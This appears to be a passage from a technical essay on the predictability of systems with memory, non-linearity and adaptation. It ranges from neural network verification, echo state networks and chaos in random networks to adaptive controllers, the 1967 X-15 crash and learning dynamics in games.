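A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of bits. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. It starts from the same constants for every text, so nothing carries over from one text to the next, and a small difference between two inputs cannot grow over time. Yet changing a single letter typically changes about half of the output bits.

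Cryptographers design cryptographic hash functions so that nobody can find out anything useful about the output without computing it. If the design succeeds, someone who wants a text whose hash begins with twenty zero bits can do no better than try one text after another, which takes about a million attempts (2²⁰) on average. Cryptographers trust these functions because attempts to find a shortcut have failed, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

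This differs from forecasting the weather because anyone can predict the hash of a particular text perfectly, in far less than a second, by running the function on another computer. The hard questions are about the whole set of possible texts, such as which of them produce a given output.

Non-linearity alone doesn't make it hard to work out which inputs give a particular output. A schoolchild can say which inputs to f(x) = x² give 9. Much of the difficulty with SHA-256 comes from applying non-linear steps repeatedly. It mixes each block of text in 64 rounds, and each round works on the result of the one before, so it has working memory during the calculation but keeps none between texts. Deep neural networks also apply non-linear steps in sequence, with each layer working on the output of earlier ones.

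A safety engineer might want to prove that a network with fixed weights never gives a dangerous output for any input in some range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the engineer knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to a linear function, and a standard method could find a dangerous input or rule one out. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

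Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. This means that anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but that a fast method for solving every case would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their argument turns logical puzzles into networks. Take the condition "x or y or not z", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The expression

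1 − max(0, 1 − (x + y + (1 − z)))

is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and a network can compute it with one ReLU. Adding up the outputs for a puzzle with n conditions gives n only if all of them hold at once. An engineer who could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach n could therefore solve any such puzzle quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in this proof, including in the step that makes continuous inputs behave like zeros and ones. It repaired them and showed that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single layer.

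NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and a useful network may not be one of them. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier tools had handled a single layer of 10 to 20. Many units did not matter for a given question, which shrank the search by a factor of ten or more. The researchers proved, for example, that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

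These proofs cover one decision at a time. The system selects one of its 45 networks based on the previous advice (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values), so the previous advice acts as memory. The system also has feedback, because its advice turns the aircraft and so changes the next inputs. A guarantee about a whole encounter would have to cover this feedback loop as well as each network in it.

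### Memory that fades

A system with both memory and non-linearity can still be easy to predict if the effects of its past die away. Boyd and Chua (1985) made this idea precise in *Fading Memory and the Problem of Approximating Nonlinear Operators with Volterra Series*. A system has fading memory if two input histories that are close in the recent past produce nearly the same output now, even if they were very different long ago. Formally, they multiply the difference between the two histories at each past moment by a weight that falls towards zero as the moment becomes more distant, and require the present outputs to be close whenever the largest weighted difference is small.

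A thermometer that records the highest temperature so far lacks fading memory, because one hot afternoon affects its reading forever unless somebody resets it. The thermostat with two thresholds also lacks fading memory, because at a steady 20 degrees its one bit of memory may date from weeks ago.

Boyd and Chua proved that any system with fading memory and a rule that doesn't change over time can be approximated, to any chosen accuracy, by a part with memory followed by a non-linear part. The first part is a finite, stable linear system that stores information about past inputs. The second is a polynomial with no memory that turns the stored numbers into the output. If time runs in steps, a polynomial of the M most recent inputs is enough. The approximation holds for all time, provided the inputs stay within fixed limits and, in continuous time, don't change too abruptly.

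So separate components for memory and non-linearity can reproduce any system of this kind, up to a small error. The theorem does not guarantee that the components will be small, and Boyd and Chua knew of no general procedure for finding them from measurements. In *Volterra Series for Nonlinear Circuits*, Boyd and Chua (1985) observe that circuits with fading memory form a very wide class, but one that excludes circuits with "truly nonlinear behavior".

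Neural network researchers arrived at a closely related idea. In a recurrent network, the units' activity at one step feeds into the next. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, considered networks of the form

x(n+1) = tanh(W·x(n) + V·u(n+1))

where x is the list of the units' activities, u is the input, and W and V are tables of fixed weights. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A network has the echo state property if its entire input history allows only one possible present state. The state is then an "echo" of the inputs, and the starting state no longer matters.

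Jaeger made practical use of this. He connected 100 units sparsely and at random, fed in a sine wave, and ignored the first 100 steps, by which time the effect of the starting state had died out. He then left the connections inside the network unchanged and calculated output weights that would turn the units' activities into a wave proportional to the seventh power of the sine. The average squared error on new data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Engineers now call the method reservoir computing. The "reservoir" can be a physical object, and the first such object was a bucket of water, according to *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025).

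A network certainly has the echo state property if multiplying by W shortens every list of differences, since tanh never widens a gap. Jaeger also showed that the property can depend on the input. His example has one unit:

x(n+1) = tanh(2·x(n) + u(n+1))

With no input, x settles near 0.96 if it starts above zero and near −0.96 if it starts below, so the unit stores one bit, the sign of its starting value, indefinitely. With a constant input of 3, runs that start at −1 and 1 are about 0.24 apart after one step and about 0.00015 apart after two, because the strong input pushes the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where differences shrink. An engineer who tested this unit only with strong inputs would wrongly conclude that its past never matters for long.

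Ortega and Rossmannek show that "echo state", "fading memory" and similar terms, which researchers have often used interchangeably, refer to different properties. One property requires two starting states to lead to the same behaviour under the same inputs, another requires inputs from the distant past to stop mattering, and some imply others only under extra conditions, such as a bounded range of states. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) proves that fading memory holds for "generic" inputs whatever the system's design, and concludes that reservoirs do not generate chaos of their own. That conclusion cannot hold for every input, because some recurrent networks are chaotic when they receive no input.

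### The transition to chaos

In 1988 the physicists Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers worked out when a large random network becomes chaotic. In their model, the activity hᵢ of each of N neurons obeys

dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ·tanh(g·hⱼ)

The first term makes activity decay. The second adds up the signals from the other neurons through random connections Jᵢⱼ, which are as likely to be negative as positive and have a typical size of J/√N. The gain g determines how strongly a neuron responds to its input.

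*Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) explains that when N is infinite, the network's behaviour changes abruptly at gJ = 1. All activity dies away below this value, while above it the silent state is unstable and the network becomes chaotic, with a positive Lyapunov exponent. Sompolinsky and his co-authors published only the main steps of the calculation, and *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) gives it in full.

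The threshold shows how memory and non-linearity combine. When activity is weak, tanh(g·h) is very close to g·h, so the network is almost linear. Activity decays at a rate of 1, while the connections can amplify some patterns at a rate of up to gJ. Above the threshold, these patterns grow. In a linear network they would grow forever, but here tanh levels off and stops the growth. The connections can therefore keep stretching small differences while the activity stays bounded, which is impossible in a finite linear system.

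Chaos does not require a large network, since the logistic map is chaotic with a single variable. Memory and non-linearity together do not guarantee chaos. John Hopfield showed in 1984 that a network of this type always settles into a steady state if the neurons in each pair influence each other equally (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ). *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks* (2024) attributes the chaos in its networks to disorder in the connections. The shape of the response function also matters, and *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015) found that some response functions do not allow a stable chaotic phase.

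*Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) stresses that the change from linear to non-linear processing is fundamentally different from the change from order to chaos, so chaos is not simply a large amount of non-linearity. A network with the echo state property can do a great deal of non-linear processing while losing every trace of its starting state.

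For most trained networks nobody can calculate a threshold, so researchers test for chaos experimentally. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks with adjustable "gates" that control what they store. The experimenter freezes the weights, feeds in a text such as a film review, then slightly disturbs one copy of the network's state and switches off the input. If the disturbed and undisturbed copies end up far apart, the network is chaotic without input. Jalan and colleagues warn that the final distance does not measure how fast the copies separated, because it cannot exceed the range of the network's activity. The test also reveals little about a network that is still receiving input, because the input may suppress differences, as it does in Jaeger's one-unit example.

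### The trade-off between memory and non-linear processing

A finite network cannot keep an unlimited record of its inputs, and non-linear processing uses some of the same capacity. Joni Dambre and colleagues introduced a way to measure this in 2012. The experimenter feeds random inputs into a system and chooses a target that depends on past inputs, such as "the input three steps ago" or "the product of the last two inputs". The next step is to find the weighted sum of the system's state variables that comes closest to the target. The capacity for that target is

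C = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the target)

which is 1 if the state contains everything needed for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if it contains nothing useful.

Repeating this for a complete set of independent targets and adding the results gives the total capacity. Dambre and colleagues proved that this total cannot exceed the number of linearly independent variables in the output, as *Dynamical phase transitions in quantum reservoir computing* (2021) explains. A device that only stores the last 100 inputs has 100 variables and uses its entire capacity for recall. A network with 100 variables that uses 40 units of capacity for products of inputs has at most 60 left for recalling the inputs themselves.

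*Distributed Kerr Nonlinearity in a Coherent All-Optical Fiber-Ring Reservoir Computer* (2019) explains that experimenters usually present results by separating targets of degree 1, which only require recall, from targets of higher degree, which involve squares or products. Readout noise lowers the total capacity. *Dynamical phase transitions in quantum reservoir computing* reports that capacity in a simulated quantum system shifted between recall and non-linear processing as the system moved from one type of behaviour to another. *Memory Capacity Analysis of Time-delay Reservoir Computing Based on Silicon Microring Resonator* (2024) refers to an "apparent universal trade-off", but notes that total capacity can be a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

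There are apparent exceptions. *Chaotic Proliferation of Relativistic Domain Walls for Reservoir Computing* (2024) simulated a magnetic device and tested its memory for recent bits and its ability to compute their parity (whether the number of ones was odd or even). As the length of the input pulses changed, one score usually rose while the other fell, but at one detector both followed a similar trend. This does not contradict the mathematical limit, because the two tasks cover only a small part of the total capacity and the device may not have been using all of its capacity.

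Networks don't always work best at the "edge of chaos", just before small differences start to grow, though many researchers once expected them to. *Optimal short-term memory before the edge of chaos* (2019) found that memory in random networks with input peaks before that point. Jalan and colleagues report work by Thomas Carroll in which the best performance also occurred away from the edge. Past the edge, networks lose some capacity because their state depends partly on small details of the starting state, which don't help to reconstruct the inputs.

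### Predictability and parallel computation

Chaos also affects how quickly a computer can simulate many steps of a system. Calculating 1,000 steps of a recurrent network seems to require 1,000 calculations in sequence, since each state depends on the last. A linear system allows a shortcut, because two linear steps combine into one linear step. With enough processors, a computer can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in about ten rounds, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

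Recent methods extend this shortcut to non-linear systems. The computer guesses the whole run at once, replaces the rule near the guess with a linear approximation, solves that in parallel, and uses the answer as its next guess. This helps only if a few rounds are enough. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether they are enough depends largely on the sign of the Lyapunov exponent. When the exponent is sufficiently negative, the total time grows only as (log T)², where T is the number of steps in the run.

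This is because the computer scores its guesses by checking whether each guessed state follows from the one before and adding up the squared mismatches. In a chaotic system, a guess can be slightly wrong at the first step and follow the rule perfectly from then on. Its total mismatch is tiny, but within a few dozen steps it may be far from the true run. The score therefore gives very little information about which way to correct the guess. In a stable system, a guess with small mismatches is always close to the true run.

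Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on random networks with different exponents. The number of corrections rose sharply as the exponent passed zero. On a modern graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than step-by-step calculation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

They also tried nine standard chaotic systems, with 30,000 steps each, and compared each one with an "observer", a second system that reconstructs the first system's full state from partial measurements. Four of the results are below.

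| System | Exponent | Corrections | Exponent of observer | Corrections for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| ABC | 0.16 | 4,243 | −0.08 | 3 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |

The sign of the exponent matters far more than its size. The Rössler system is barely chaotic by this measure but needed almost as many corrections as the Lorenz system, while Chua's circuit needed far fewer. The observers also show that steady measurements can make a non-linear calculation predictable even when the measured system is chaotic.

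These results apply to one family of methods, so they do not prove that chaotic systems have no shortcuts. The logistic map, for example, is chaotic, yet its angle formula gives any later value directly. A growing exponent is also not an obstacle if the system is linear. Gonzalez and colleagues classify a system as "unpredictable" even if it only doubles, but their method solves any linear system in a single correction and fails only when growth is combined with non-linearity.

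Engineers can apply this work by restricting a network's weights so that its exponent stays negative. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a language model with seven billion parameters whose designers did something similar. Such a system has memory and non-linearity, but its designers choose one aspect of its overall behaviour in advance, which is that small differences should disappear.

### Fixed rules with undecidable behaviour

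In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described a form of unpredictability that remains even if the starting state is known exactly. He showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions can, in principle, carry out any computation, using its exact position as the data. No algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever reach a given region, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

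A single number can store unlimited data in its digits. Halving the binary number 0.1011 and adding one half puts a new 1 at the front, giving 0.11011. Doubling a number and dropping the whole part removes the front digit. Two such numbers can represent the tape to the left and right of the reading head in a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with endless memory. Only the step that reads or drops a digit is non-linear, and that is enough non-linearity to simulate the machine.

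Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag applied the same idea to recurrent networks in the 1990s. They built a network with 886 units and fixed weights that can run any program, provided its activities have unlimited precision. In 2004, Matthew Cook published the proof that rule 110 can also run any program, but the automaton needs an endless row of cells. In all these systems the memory has no upper limit and does not fade. If old information always faded, the system could not keep the data for an arbitrarily long computation.

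Undecidability can also affect averages, which is more serious for a designer than failing to predict exact states. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) studied the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each take the value 0 or 1 and interact with their neighbours. They designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy arrangement performs a logical operation, with the input on one edge and the output on the opposite edge. They then fitted these blocks together so that each layer of the grid represents one time step of a cellular automaton. A magnetic field along the first edge sets the automaton's starting row.

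They then added large blocks that are all 0 or all 1, depending on a single bit of the automaton. The proportion of spins with value 1 across the whole grid, called the magnetisation, now depends on how the automaton behaves in the long run. Magnetisation is one of the simplest large-scale properties, but no algorithm can calculate it for every infinite grid of this kind. It also follows that for at least one particular grid, the value cannot be proved.

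Loosemore welcomed this result, though he said he needed only the weaker claim that such properties can be practically impossible to work with. The result weakens the hope that averages will always be predictable when details are not. But Gu and colleagues built their grids specifically to contain computers, and they acknowledge that many Ising systems are solvable.

Their grids are also infinite, and they accept that most scientists would regard any finite system as computable. They argue in defence that physicists rely on infinite systems to understand real ones, for example to explain phase transitions. This is a fair point about physical theory. If the magnetisation of an infinite grid is uncomputable, there can be no general formula for how large a simulated grid must be before its magnetisation is close to the infinite value. But someone studying one particular finite grid does not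 need such a formula.

A deterministic system with a finite number of states and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Running it until that happens answers any question about its long-term behaviour. Siegelmann and Sontag's network becomes such a system on an ordinary computer, which keeps only about 53 binary digits of each number. Noise has a similar effect in physical devices. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a small amount of noise can reduce such networks to the power of a machine with finitely many states.

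Finite systems can still be impossible to check in practice. A 300-bit system has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, as many as there are combinations of cases in one of the aircraft networks, so waiting for the system to repeat may be hopeless. An analyst then needs structure that shortens the search. The 100-cell shift register has such a structure, and 200 bits of output are enough to find it.

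## What does adaptation add?

The smallest useful adaptive system is a controller with one adjustable number, and it has a complete solution. The plant it controls is

x′ = ax + u

where x is a quantity the engineer wants to hold at zero, such as a temperature error, and x′ is its rate of change. The controller's push is u, and a is a fixed number that the engineer doesn't know. If a is positive and the controller does nothing, x grows exponentially. The controller pushes back in proportion to x:

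u = −kx

Together these give x′ = (a − k)x, so x dies away if the gain k is larger than a. Since the engineer can't choose k without knowing a, the gain adapts by the rule

k′ = γx²

where γ (gamma) is a positive number that sets the speed. The gain keeps rising until x reaches zero.

This loop has all three properties. The gain k is a memory of past errors, and its growth is adaptation because it changes how the controller responds. The plant is linear, and the whole loop would be linear if k were fixed, but the product kx makes it non-linear when k varies. Gradient descent, the usual rule for training neural networks, is adaptation in the same sense, but it adjusts many weights instead of one gain.

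To solve the loop, look at the rate of change of x²:

(x²)′ = 2xx′ = 2(a − k)x² = (2/γ)(a − k)k′

Integrating both sides gives

γx² + (k − a)² = γx₀² + (k₀ − a)²

where x₀ and k₀ are the starting values. The left side never changes, so on a graph of √γ·x against k the loop travels along a circle centred on the point where k = a and x = 0. It stops when x reaches zero, where the gain is

k = a + √((a − k₀)² + γx₀²)

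For a = γ = x₀ = 1 and k₀ = 0, the final gain is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The error rises from 1 to about 1.41 because the gain starts too low. It begins to fall at time 0.62, when the gain k passes 1.

*Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) does this calculation for a plant that also multiplies the push by an unknown constant. The controller works for every such plant whose constant is positive, but if the constant were negative, every rise in the gain would drive x further from zero. According to *Distributed adaptive stabilization* (2021), engineers first used the approach in the 1970s, and a paper by Christopher Byrnes and Jan Willems set out the conditions under which it works for larger linear systems.

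So a system that combines memory, adaptation and non-linearity isn't necessarily hard to predict or design. The designer started with the overall behaviour, deciding that x should go to zero, and can prove that the rule achieves this for every value of a. But this is one small loop, and Loosemore was writing about systems of many interacting components.

The loop's one difference from the easily predicted systems of the last section is that its memory never fades. If x starts at 2 instead of 1, the gain ends at 3.24 and stays there. Someone who sees only that x is now zero cannot tell which gain the controller has reached.

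### How the same loop fails

Suppose a constant disturbance d also acts on the plant, so that x′ = (a − k)x + d. The error can no longer stay at zero. Once the gain is large, x settles close to d/(k − a), and the adaptation rule becomes

k′ ≈ γd²/(k − a)²

Integrating this gives

k ≈ a + (3γd²t)^(1/3)

The gain therefore rises slowly forever. Berger and colleagues give an exact example with a = 0, γ = 1 and a disturbance that approaches 3. The gain is 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1), which grows at the rate the formula predicts.

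In the ideal plant a rising gain does no harm to x, which only gets smaller. But real actuators, such as motors and valves, take time to respond. Let the push pass through two stages that each have a lag of 0.1 time units. Small ripples then grow or shrink as e^(st), where s solves

(s − a)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0

With a = 1, multiplying out gives

s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0

By a standard test, every ripple dies away if k is above 1 and 19 × 80 is greater than 100(k − 1). The loop is therefore stable only while k is between 1 and 16.2. With d = γ = 1, the gain k reaches 16.2 after about 15.2³/3, or 1,170 time units. The table shows the loop up to that point, using the approximate formula for k.

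| Time | Gain | Error x | Time for a ripple to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 0.149 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 0.087 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 0.069 | 7.7 |
| 1,170 | 16.2 | 0.066 | Never |

Beyond 16.2, ripples grow. A larger ripple means a larger x², which raises the gain faster and makes the next ripple larger still. The loop cannot recover because the gain never falls. Ripples grow slowly at first, taking roughly another 140 time units to become a hundred times larger, so the loop may be unrecoverable well before anyone notices.

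A long record of good behaviour therefore does not necessarily show that a system is stable. The error in this loop shrinks for more than a thousand time units while adaptation uses up the margin of safety. A better test is to disturb the system slightly from time to time and measure how long the response takes to die out, because that time increases more than tenfold between time 100 and time 1,000.

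The failure is also predictable, since anyone who knows about the lags and the disturbance can calculate roughly when it will happen. If an engineer leaves them out, the proof of stability is valid only for a system without them.

### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. It climbed above 100 kilometres, where the air is too thin for its tail surfaces to have much effect, then fell back into dense air, where moving them slightly was enough to turn it. One of the three planes had a controller that adjusted its own gain. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the gain rose until the control system began to oscillate at the edge of instability. A "gain changer" measured these oscillations and lowered the gain whenever they became too large.

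The system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961, and for much of that time adaptation made the plane easier to predict. The plane's response to the pilot hardly varied between flight conditions. In a simulator, the system kept the plane controllable even after engineers had altered the aerodynamics so much that nobody could fly it unaided.

But the gain often missed its target. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation, so during a descent the gain sometimes stayed at its maximum while the thickening air made the controls more powerful. On two flights, large signals overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation that the gain changer was supposed to measure. Each time, the gain rose past the safe level and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

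On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, the motor of an experiment in a wingtip pod began to arc in the thin air, disturbing the plane's electrical system. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes what followed. Three minutes later, Major Michael Adams reported a spin. The plane came out of the spin after three turns, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller began an oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits as fast as they could move. The plane broke up 17 seconds after that, killing Adams.

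The adaptive controller did not start the accident, but NASA (2015) concludes that it contributed, because the oscillation prevented the plane from pulling out of the dive. Barshi and colleagues blame the break-up on the loads from this oscillation. They think the flight could probably have been saved if ground controllers had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared, and that the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control. The 1971 report gives a slightly different account, in which the overloaded system could no longer damp the plane's motion, which continued until the forces exceeded the strength of the structure. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call this accident the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive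 flight control.

Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate when its gain was near the maximum. Jeb Orr, who worked on the later analysis, told NASA that designers relying only on simulation might have missed this case, but that an approximate method from the early twentieth century explains it. Engineers could have understood this type of failure in advance, but nobody foresaw the electrical fault that led to it or the way several minor faults would combine.

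### What the stability proofs left out

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several general adaptive controllers were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that no physical machine satisfies the assumptions behind these proofs. The proofs assumed that designers knew certain facts about the plant's structure exactly and that there were no persistent disturbances. Every real plant has some fast behaviour that the model leaves out, such as the lags in the example above, and small disturbances, such as mains hum, are always present.

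Rohrs and colleagues traced the problem to a sequence of operations that all these controllers shared. The controller multiplies the error by another signal, adds up the products over time, and multiplies the total by that same signal. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a non-zero average, just as the square of a sine wave averages one half. The total then grows without limit, and so does the gain. At a high enough gain, the fast behaviour missing from the model makes the loop unstable.

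Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive controllers with confidence, because instability could result "with high probability". The mathematics alone did not support so strong a conclusion, since how soon a loop fails depends on the size of the disturbance and the speed of adaptation. The X-15 system had completed dozens of flights despite its faults. The journal version of the paper (1985) appeared with a commentary by Karl Åström and a note in which an editor wrote that the paper had caused years of discussion.

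An incomplete model can also produce irregular behaviour without any such breakdown. Mareels and Bitmead (1986), in *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control*, showed this with a controller that works in discrete steps. The following loop is of the same kind and needs only arithmetic. The plant is

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·y(t−1) + u(t)

but the engineer doesn't know about the b term. The controller uses u(t) = −θ(t)·y(t) and adapts by

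θ(t+1) = θ(t) + y(t+1)/y(t)

If b were zero, this would be perfect. The ratio y(t+1)/y(t) would equal a − θ(t), so a single correction would make θ equal to a, and y would be zero from the next step. If b is not zero, the gain error e = θ − a follows a rule of its own:

e(t+2) = b / (e(t+1) − e(t))

Here are two runs with b = 0.01 that start almost identically.

| Step | Gain error, first run | Gain error, second run |
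|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 9 | −0.285 | −0.215 |
| 11 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 13 | 0.165 | −0.447 |

By step 13 the two gains are unrelated, yet y has shrunk by a factor of more than a trillion in both runs, because each step multiplies it by e(t+1) − e(t), which is usually well below 1. Mareels and Bitmead call this "chaotic and periodic stabilization" in their paper's subtitle. A forecaster can predict that the output will be practically zero, but not what the gain will be.

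Control engineers also found loops that alternate between long quiet periods and sudden bursts of oscillation. A quiet output contains almost no information about the plant, so the gain can drift unnoticed. When the drift makes the loop unstable, the burst supplies the missing information, and the gain returns to a good value before drifting again.

### Repairs, and what the designer must know

One way to keep a gain from creeping upwards is to stop adapting whenever |x| is at most some tolerance λ, as in a version of the controller that Berger and colleagues describe. The error then approaches the range from −λ to λ instead of going to zero. In the example with d = 1, a tolerance of 0.2 stops the gain at 1 + 1/0.2 = 6, which is safe.

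They consider this a minor drawback because the designer can choose any tolerance above zero. That is true for their plant, which has no lags. With the two lags of 0.1, a tolerance of 0.05 would let the gain rise towards 21, well past the limit of 16.2. The smallest safe tolerance is about 0.066, and an engineer needs to know something about both the lags and the disturbance to calculate it.

A second repair lets the gain leak slowly, using the rule k′ = γx² − σk. With σ = 0.01, the gain under the same disturbance levels off near 5.3. The drawback is that without a disturbance, the gain falls until it is only just large enough, and x settles at 0.1, whereas the original controller would have brought it to zero.

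The designer can also set a fixed upper limit on the gain. A limit of 10 would work here if the designer could be sure that a is below 10 and that the lags are short enough. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a refined version of this idea in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, keeping the adaptive parameters inside a region chosen in advance. They prove that the system tolerates unmodelled dynamics if the plant is linear and the controller can measure the plant's whole state. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists guaranteed robustness margins among the recent milestones of adaptive control.

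All three repairs require some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary, but much less than a fixed controller would, since a rough upper limit is easier to find than an exact value.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky used simulations to test how modern control methods might have performed in the 1967 accident. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. With its original controller, the simulated plane drifted off its heading, went into a spinning dive and showed the oscillating gain. With a modern adaptive controller, it recovered and completed the flight. They conclude that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the fault and designed the new controller after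 the accident, and their simulation did not reproduce some of the reported events, including the pilot's recovery from the spin. The results do show that adaptation can cope with a large, sudden change in a plant.

There is also a theorem about how much ignorance any feedback can overcome. In 2000, Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo considered plants of the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

where f is an unknown function and w is a disturbance that stays within unknown bounds. They measured the controller's ignorance by a number L, roughly the steepest average slope f can have over long distances. They proved that one controller can keep the state bounded for every plant with L below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91, and that no controller can do so for any larger range, however much it remembers.

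Their controller adapts by recording each state it visits and how the plant responded there. To choose the next push, it finds the recorded state nearest to the present one, predicts the same response, and aims for the middle of the range visited so far. The number of records grows without limit. Yao (2026) proves in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* that six are always enough if the controller discards a record whenever its neighbours on either side are close enough together. In a simulated power converter, Yao's version kept between two and six records, while the finest version of an earlier scheme kept between 171 and 190.

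This system has memory, adaptation and a plant that may be strongly non-linear, but the designer can still guarantee that its state will stay bounded for every plant up to an exact limit. The guarantee is weak because it does not specify how wide the bounds are or where within them the state will go.

### When adaptation makes a system more regular

Adaptation can remove chaos as well as cause it. Fournier, Spallanzani and Urbani (2026), in *Learning limit cycles via Hebbian synaptic plasticity*, studied large random systems similar to the chaotic networks of the last section. They added Hebbian connections, which strengthen between units that are active together and otherwise decay. These connections turn the present state into a blend of recent states, weighted towards those most like the present one, and so pull the system back towards states it was in recently.

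The researchers fed a regular wave into the system, let the connections adapt for a long time, and then switched off the wave and froze the connections. Without the wave or the adaptation, the system was chaotic. If the wave and the adaptation had both been strong enough, the system kept repeating a regular cycle by itself. With a weaker wave, the system could stop changing after strong adaptation, but it remained chaotic after weak adaptation.

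Each network has a predictable rhythm, but its period differs from those of other networks. In simulations with 1,024 units, averaging many networks with different periods made the oscillation seem to fade. Forecasting averages, the usual advice when details are unpredictable, would fail here because the average hides a regularity that is obvious in any single run.

The measured effect of adaptation depends on when the experimenter freezes the connections, just as a neural network behaves differently before and after training. If the connections keep changing for too long after the wave stops, the rhythm dies out.

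A system can also appear to adapt when it does not. Samanta, Hazan and Levin (2026), in *Training Ecosystems*, simulated two animal populations under fixed equations and repeatedly added extra animals to one of them. They measured how long that population took to return to within 5 per cent of its previous level. Across about 220,000 versions of the model, recovery time grew with repetition in 30 per cent, shrank in 3 per cent and showed no trend in the rest. Psychologists call a growing response sensitisation and a shrinking one habituation, and count both as simple forms of learning.

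Samanta and colleagues describe the ecosystem as learning, but the model's rule never changes. If the populations returned to the same state before each addition, the response would be the same every time. The changing response must therefore come from small differences in the state left after each recovery. An experimenter who sees only the responses cannot tell whether a system's rule has changed or its state has merely kept a trace of its past.

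### Learners that adapt to each other

So far, the plant has not adapted to the controller. If it does, each learner is trying to adjust to something that changes in response to its own adjustments.

In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer analysed two players who learn rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses rock, paper and scissors with certain probabilities, and shifts towards whichever moves would do best against the other player's current mixture. If pᵢ is the probability of move i, the rule is

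pᵢ′ = pᵢ × (expected payoff of move i − the player's average payoff)

Against an opponent who never changes, the learner ends up always playing the best reply, such as paper against someone who plays rock too often. When both players learn and one always wins what the other loses, they never settle down. The product of the two players' six probabilities of playing rock, paper or scissors stays constant, and it is largest when every probability is one third. Players who start anywhere else can therefore never reach that point.

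When two players learn by repeatedly playing rock-paper-scissors, their strategies cycle regularly if a tie is worth nothing to either of them. Sato and his co-authors found that if a tie gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss, the learning can become chaotic, so nobody can forecast for long which move either player will favour.

The long-run averages are still known exactly. Because the product is constant, no probability can approach zero, and the learning rule then implies that each player's average probability for each move tends to one third. This resembles the logistic map, whose exact values soon become unpredictable although its long-run distribution is known. Here, however, the chaos comes from mutual adaptation and disappears if either player stops learning.

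Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer (2013) studied how common this behaviour is in games with randomly chosen payoffs and many more moves than the three in rock-paper-scissors. Whether players settled down depended mainly on how far their interests conflicted and how quickly they forgot past results. Players who forgot quickly usually converged on stable behaviour. When players had long memories and mostly opposed interests, cycles and chaos were common, often with so many independent directions of variation that the play looked random.

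Drawing payoffs at random is a reasonable way to study typical behavior when nothing else is known about a game. It is less informative about games such as chess or an auction, where players can exploit structure in the payoffs. The result does show that memory can make adaptation less stable, since the players who kept more information about the past were the ones who failed to settle.

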